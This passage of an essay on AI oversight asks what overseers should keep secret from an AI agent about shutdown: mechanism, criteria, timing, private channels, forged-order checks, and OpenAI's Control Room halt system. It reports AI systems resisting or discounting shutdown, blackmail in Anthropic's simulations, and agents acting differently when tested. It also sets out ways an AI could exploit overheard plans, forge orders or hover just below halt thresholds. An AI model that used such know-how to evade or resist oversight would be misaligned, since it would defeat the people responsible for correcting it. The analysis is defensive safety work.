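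Thorstad objects that this indifference can waste a lot of useful work. Suppose a game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more and brings an extra coin within reach. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but the indifferent agent presses it only half the time, and would still do so if the extra moves were worth a thousand coins. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax, and doubts that they are justified unless the danger of resistance is well established. Secrecy also has drawbacks, though, so the fair comparison is between those drawbacks and these losses.

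### Mechanism, criteria and timing

A shutdown plan has at least three parts: the mechanism (how people stop the AI), the criteria (the conditions under which they would stop it), and the timing (when they will stop it).

| Part of the plan | Example | What an AI could gain by knowing it | What to keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Operators disable the agent's accounts, then switch off its servers | A chance to look for weaknesses | Passwords and signing keys |
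| Criteria | Halt the agent if it uses an account without permission | A chance to stay just inside the rules | The detailed tests, but not the rules |
| Timing | Thursday at 09:00 | A deadline to act before | The time, until the halt is complete |

The shutdown mechanism is the part of the plan that gains least from secrecy. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is known. The mechanism also has to work when the person who designed it may be on holiday, and a procedure that only two people know could fail if neither is available. The passwords and the private keys that overseers use to sign a halt order do need to be secret, because an agent that obtained them could lock people out or forge an order to resume.

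It is harder to judge whether the criteria for a shutdown should be secret. A well-behaved agent that knows what would get it halted can avoid doing those things, as overseers want. But a devious one could use the same knowledge to do as much harm as possible without being halted. Overseers can announce the rules but not which actions they will check, or how, just as schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. Claude Opus 4 behaved differently when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real, which is a good reason to make the checks hard to recognise.

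If the four people can keep only one thing secret from the agent, it should be the time of the shutdown. The time is a small piece of information that only a few people need, and it only has to stay secret until the shutdown is complete. A leak would also be especially damaging, because the agent would learn how long it has.

Regular drills can hide the timing of a shutdown even from an agent that notices the first step. Suppose the overseers briefly halt the agent once a week, at varying times, and permanently halt it once a year. Only 1 in 53 halts would then be permanent, and an agent that resisted every halt would reveal this in a drill long before the real one. The drills would also show whether the mechanism works. However, each drill interrupts the agent's work, and drills don't hide the timing if the real halt begins differently, for example with the company lawyer in the room.

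### An off switch when both sides know different things

A mathematical model shows that secrecy can also have surprising effects on an AI that shares its overseers' goals. The model builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In that game, an AI assistant wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human is rational and fully informed, the assistant can't do better than wait, because the human will make the right choice.

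Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other doesn't. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has a program that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides receive the same number of points if the program runs:

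| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program doesn't run, the score is zero. Suppose the assistant always waits for the human to decide. On version 1.0, the human expects an average score of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses to run the program. On version 2.0, the human expects (−1 + 5)/2 = +2 and agrees. The average score over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

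The pair can do better if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks first only when it has the new one. The human can then infer from a request that the program is new, so the human refuses on version 1.0, which avoids the crash, and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant now bypasses the off switch half the time, even though its only goal is to help.

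Talking would solve the problem in this example. If the assistant could tell the human which program it had, it could always wait, the human would always choose correctly, and the average would be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. But the assistant may have more to report than its messages can convey. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant is in one of three situations. If it can send no messages, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to distinguish two of the situations and acts without asking in the third. With three messages, it can describe its situation completely, so it again always waits. A little communication can therefore lead the assistant to defer less than it would with none.

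With the paper's exact numbers, another strategy for the two-message game, in which the assistant always waits, earns the same average score of 9.75. Slightly raising one of the payoffs breaks the tie in favour of acting without asking, so the general result holds.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving an AI assistant less information can also make it defer less. They imagine an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer who may be a novice or an expert. If the assistant can tell "some" bugs from "many", it asks before fixing "some". If it can't, it fixes the bugs without asking in both cases, because asking every time would be worse than making an occasional mistake. A helpful agent may therefore consult its overseers less if they keep it poorly informed.

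Secrecy isn't always harmful. In the same model, an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to wait, so asking is worthwhile only when the human has some private knowledge. Because secrecy can make an agent more or less obedient, overseers can't assume that an uninformed agent will obey.

Deferring less isn't a failure within the game either, since it raises a score that both sides share. It becomes worrying if the score leaves out something people care about, such as keeping the final decision. Garber and colleagues list other simplifications: the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, and the game lasts a single round. They also leave open whether situations like their examples are common in practice.

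The model doesn't cover an AI whose goals differ from the human's. If the assistant in the file example received a point whenever the program ran, regardless of what happened to the computer, it would never wait, and no message from the human would change that. The theorem that more information never lowers the best achievable score also depends on the shared goal. An opponent can use extra information to do damage, as in the chess variant. The game therefore gives overseers no reason to reveal their plans to an AI they distrust.

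Thorstad makes a related point, that an AI that does care what people want could learn from a shutdown request that people have seen a danger it may have missed. If it takes that warning seriously, it could come to prefer being off. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Shutting down such an AI in secret gives it no chance to cooperate. But overseers may not know whether their AI cares what people want until they ask it to shut down.

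### What secrecy costs

If a company keeps its shutdown criteria secret, outsiders can't check whether it follows them. It could raise the threshold for a halt when halting would be expensive, and only the people who made the decision would know. A secret mechanism also has fewer reviewers, so its mistakes are likely to last longer.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how rules about sensitive information can affect outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The next month three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety there. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to limit outside auditors' work.

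In the letter, the three also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the dismissals. Two of the three had worked closely with people outside the company, and said they had followed its norms while it was still developing some of its policies. The three argued that if previously normal conduct could lead to sudden dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

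OpenAI rejects this account. According to CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also denied abandoning its safety commitment. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and the letter includes no survey or other measure of how many colleagues are afraid.

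The same thing could happen with a shutdown plan, although the dispute was not about one. Suppose an engineer notices that the halt procedure no longer works after a software update. If the engineer isn't sure who is allowed to know that the procedure exists, saying nothing may seem safest, and the fault would go unrepaired. The four people can reduce this risk by writing down, before an incident, which parts of the plan are confidential, who may discuss them and whom to tell about a fault.

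Narrow secrecy is also easier to maintain. People and AI agents keep access they no longer need, and it is much easier to keep one date from them than a whole plan. In the letter's example, Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the company to remove it when it was no longer needed. According to Korbak and colleagues, the IT department failed to do so, and Wang later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI may see the incident differently.

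Outside auditors don't need to know when the next halt will happen either. They can examine the mechanism, watch a drill and compare past halts with the published criteria. If they have to investigate a particular decision, they can usually do it afterwards.

These experiments didn't measure the effect on trust between people and AI systems, so it is harder to assess, but some results are cause for concern. In Anthropic's simulations, some models dismissed the assurance that their replacement shared their priorities because they couldn't verify it, and one model took the executive's affair into account when judging the executive's word. Gemini treated a genuine shutdown instruction as a possible trick. If people often mislead AI systems about what will happen to them, later systems may learn this from published accounts and discount honest messages too, including one that would otherwise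 have persuaded them to stop.

Withholding information probably does less damage than lying. The four people could tell their agent openly that they sometimes discuss it in private and may halt it without notice, and that it should then stop at once, even in the middle of a task. This is honest, gives the agent the kind of clear priority that worked in DeepMind's test, and doesn't reveal the shutdown date.

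## Communications in published emergency plans

The four people can agree among themselves what to tell their agent and what to keep from it. A government might need help from thousands of people in many countries if it faced a loss of control, meaning that humans could no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Since 2025, RAND, a US research organisation, and several others have published plans and exercises for such an emergency. Most of the responses they propose depend on people talking to each other, but the plans and exercises contain little about whether the AI might be listening.

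### Four simulated security council meetings

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran in 2025 with a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

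In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

All four groups responded to the second turn with measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Players in one group pointed out that such an AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary channels would be unreliable. They asked for a secure and trusted way to communicate.

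That specific warning came from only one of the four runs, although the report's opening summary says that "many participants" saw a need for secure communications. The players had no time to prepare, so the other three groups may not have reached the subject. Still, as far as the published account shows, they planned a worldwide response without asking whether their telephones would work.

Smith and colleagues don't discuss how to keep the planning secret from the AI, but some of the players' ideas would depend on that secrecy. In two groups, players discussed what to tell the public, and some suggested that civilians might destroy dangerous machines. An AI could read a public appeal to do this as soon as civilians did, so officials would have to finish any steps that relied on surprise before issuing it.

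Other ideas depended on knowing who had sent a message. All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis. If China had launched the attack, players wanted to mobilise against it, but if an AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought the two responses were incompatible. An AI that could forge a message between the two governments might therefore push them towards the wrong response.

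### What other plans leave open

Some emergency measures would damage the communications that people need to carry them out. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND scientist Vermeer (2025) considers three last resorts: nuclear detonations in space that damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer doubts that any of them would work reliably.

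An internet shutdown would at best contain the AI, so people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet. The shutdown could also hurt people more than the AI. One way to carry it out is to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, but a capable AI might not need the names. Another is to disconnect the buildings where networks join, which would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. A plan with that many participants would be hard to hide from an AI that could read even a few of their messages.

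Vermeer concludes that people need to coordinate and plan before a crisis, but doesn't address how to keep those plans confidential. This is difficult for the nuclear option, for example, because other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. They would need a credible warning, which could also alert the AI to the attack.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental incidents from adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, several AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately undermines human control, and people respond in stages. They might first monitor and isolate the system, then cut off networks and computing power, and finally shut down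 the electricity supply. Officials have to authorise these measures and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Unlike a circuit-breaker, which trips without discussion, the staged response requires officials to confer. It applies to the incidents in which an AI would have the most reason to listen in. The framework's executive summary doesn't cover how officials would confer without revealing their next step to the AI.

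Gruetzemacher also argues that credible containment measures could deter an AI by making the result of a takeover attempt less certain. Deterrence works only if the AI knows that the measures exist, which is a reason to publish them. But if the AI overheard officials agreeing that they would never shut off the electricity, that threat would no longer deter it. Officials can therefore disclose that the measures exist while keeping private whether they would use them.

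*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about recognising an emergency. It reports that the industry has no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends drills, whistleblower protection and more information sharing, and asks governments to consider mandatory reporting. None of the recommendations in its summary concerns hiding plans from an AI, and several would spread information more widely. Wider sharing makes sense while governments know too little, but each new recipient may have an AI assistant that indexes incoming mail. Developers and governments should therefore agree in advance how to send sensitive reports.

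*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to detect approaching threats. It lists seven behaviours to watch for, including scheming, deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. At level 5, people's attempts to correct the AI no longer work.

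The purpose is to let organisations agree on responses before an AI crosses a threshold. The paper's executive summary cites evidence that some AI systems change their behaviour when they detect a test, but it doesn't discuss whether the AI should be able to read its overseers' assessment. If such a system learned that one more incident would raise the warning level, it might hide the next one more carefully.

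### Preparing a separate channel

People who respond to ordinary cyberattacks already have to keep the intruder from reading their plans. They use out-of-band communication, a channel that doesn't depend on the systems they think are compromised. According to ArmorText's podcast *Out-of-Band or Out of Luck*, the FBI advises organisations to plan for such a channel in case they can't trust email and internet calls. ArmorText sells these channels and so has an interest in promoting them, but the advice also applies to other companies' products.

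The podcast's guest, Aubrey Wade, who works on disaster recovery at a US bank, explains that programs such as Teams and Slack are tied to a company's central login system. An intruder with the right credentials can read the responders' plans there and stay ahead of them, so a separate channel needs its own logins.

The first step is to agree on the channel before an incident. Wade warns against asking people to trust a tool they have never seen with confidential information. The four people also have to consider their devices, because a new messaging app offers no protection if their agent can read the phone's screen. They could buy phones that have no AI assistant and never connect to company accounts, or agree on a room to meet in.

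The group should then exchange phone numbers and codes in person, on paper. An emailed list would show the agent where the conversation would move. Paper also avoids relying on a phone's address book. In the case of the Signal chat about Yemen, an address book had a journalist's number saved under an official's name. The group also needs a rule for lost phones and should decide in advance who may add a lawyer or an outside expert.

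Wade recommends short, frequent drills that measure how long it takes to assemble everyone and whether anyone goes back to email. Without practice, Wade says, it could take two hours to reach the people needed for a decision. Regular drills also make it less obvious when the group uses the channel for a real incident, just as fixed meetings hide an urgent one.

Finally, the group has to decide what will trigger a switch to the separate channel. Wade's examples include signs that an intruder has compromised the login system or is trying to access email, and unfamiliar faces on an incident call. These triggers work less well for an office agent, because reading email is part of its job. The four people need a trigger based on the subject instead. Any discussion of restricting, retraining or halting the agent should begin on the separate channel, because the agent would already learn a lot from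 a message in the office chat such as "let's move this to the other phones".

A separate channel can have its own weaknesses. ArmorText's founder, Navroop Mitter, describes a web portal that companies used to coordinate their responses to attacks. Attackers obtained the login details of a client's outside lawyers and gained access to the lawyers' other cases as well. Mitter doesn't name the companies and sells a competing product, so his account is weak evidence of how common such failures are, but it is still a good reason not to let one password give access to every conversation.

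### Telling a genuine order from a forged one

Even on a private channel, the four people need to know who is speaking. An agent that has taken meeting notes for months may have hours of recordings of their voices, more than current software needs to imitate them. It has probably also read enough of their email to copy how they write. Wade's advice for incident response includes verifying the identity of everyone on a call, especially when many outsiders join at once.

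Digital signatures are the best check for orders that people send by computer. Gruetzemacher recommends a related protection for autonomous systems, in which the hardware accepts only commands with cryptographic authorisation. When people speak by phone or suspect that the computers holding their signing keys are compromised, they can use simpler checks:

| Check | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
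| Call-back | The recipient hangs up and rings the sender on a number written down earlier | The AI controls the phone system, or the recipient uses a number from the suspicious message |
| Shared code | The sender gives the next unused code from a list that both people have on paper | A camera has seen the list, or the recipient accepts an old code |
| Two-person approval | Two overseers confirm the order separately | The AI can forge both confirmations through the same system |

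Each code must work only once, because an AI that overheard a reusable code could repeat it in a cloned voice. A code proves only that the caller has the list, so the recipient should also repeat the order back, in case the AI has altered part of a genuine call or the sender has misspoken.

Two-person approval helps most when the confirmations come by different routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance of forging any one confirmation. If the two attempts are independent, it has only a 1% chance of forging both. But if both confirmations go through one chat program, and the AI forges them by breaking into that program, the chance of forging both is still 10%.

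The approval rule must also work when someone is asleep or on a plane. If each of the four people is independently reachable 90% of the time, a rule that requires two particular people to approve the order can be met 81% of the time, while a rule that lets any two of the four approve it can be met 99.6% of the time.

Overseers can apply different rules to different orders. If somebody forges an order to halt the office agent, the company loses some work, but a forged order to resume can restart an AI that its overseers had reason to stop. A sensible rule therefore lets one person halt the agent but requires two to restart it. An AI that controls hospital equipment might need two approvals for either order, because halting it could hurt patients.

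### Halting first and discussing later

People need to discuss less in secret beforehand if they can stop an AI quickly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how Control Room works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training, and can raise an alert or pause a job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software running that model finds that the job no longer has permission and rejects the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software briefly stores earlier permissions. OpenAI is trying to make the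 halt immediate.

Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service is restored. An AI therefore couldn't keep running by disabling Control Room, though it might if it could make the system give false permissions. The design also makes it less important for a halt order to get through, because the models stop if an AI cuts their connection to Control Room.

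According to 凤凰网, the system covers all research jobs that use OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to others. OpenAI's public services have separate emergency controls.

Stopping a model's output won't recall an email that the model has already sent, and it may not stop an ordinary program that the model has started on another computer. A copy of the model running outside OpenAI's systems wouldn't need permission from Control Room. The 35-second figure is therefore most useful for an AI that is still contained.

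People can halt such an AI first and discuss it later. A 35-second halt without advance notice would give a model much less time to react than it had in Anthropic's blackmail demonstration, and it couldn't act on anything its overseers said while it was stopped. Some halts would be unnecessary. If false alarms stopped an agent for one hour a week, it would lose about 0.6% of its running time.

Deciding to stop a job can take far longer than stopping it. OpenAI's August 2026 rule allows up to an hour between detecting worrying activity and ordering a pause, so a halt through Control Room would add only about 1% to that maximum wait. Letting the monitoring system pause a job itself avoids most of this wait when the evidence is clear.

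If an emergency response is automatic, nobody has to call a meeting that the model might notice. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI's systems stop a job if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

Other emergencies need human judgement, but people can still agree on the criteria in advance. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what was happening instead of responding. Like the criminals in the scenario, a rogue AI could use such a delay, and it would learn more from a long debate than from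 a short order.

Chatham House, a British international affairs institute, similarly recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements so that governments don't have to negotiate from scratch during an AI crisis. An AI that learns of such an agreement may find out what would trigger a response, but not when the response will happen. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a good halt mechanism should still work when the AI knows the rules.

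### What people still need to discuss in private

After a halt, the four people must decide whether to restart their agent. The agent can't listen while it is stopped, but an automatic transcriber could still record the discussion, and the agent might read the transcript after a restart. It would then learn which evidence had worried its overseers and which arguments had reassured them. Other AI systems in the office may also be running. The group therefore still needs the separate channel or a private room after a successful halt.

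Some decisions also take too long to keep the AI switched off throughout. If the company plans to retrain or replace the agent next month, it may have to warn customers and test the new version while the old one is still working. A 35-second halt protects the company if the agent reacts badly, but it doesn't keep the plan secret from the agent in the meantime.

Overseers may need to discuss the safeguards too. OpenAI's monitoring system uses AI models, so staff who suspect it has missed something shouldn't discuss their suspicions where those models can read them. The same applies when staff change the detailed tests behind a threshold after finding that an agent has been staying just below it.

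Gruetzemacher's framework also depends on judging whether an incident is accidental or adversarial, which people can't fully settle in advance. A deliberate attempt to escape control might at first look like a software fault. If an AI overheard its overseers leaning towards that explanation, it would know which evidence to leave to support it.
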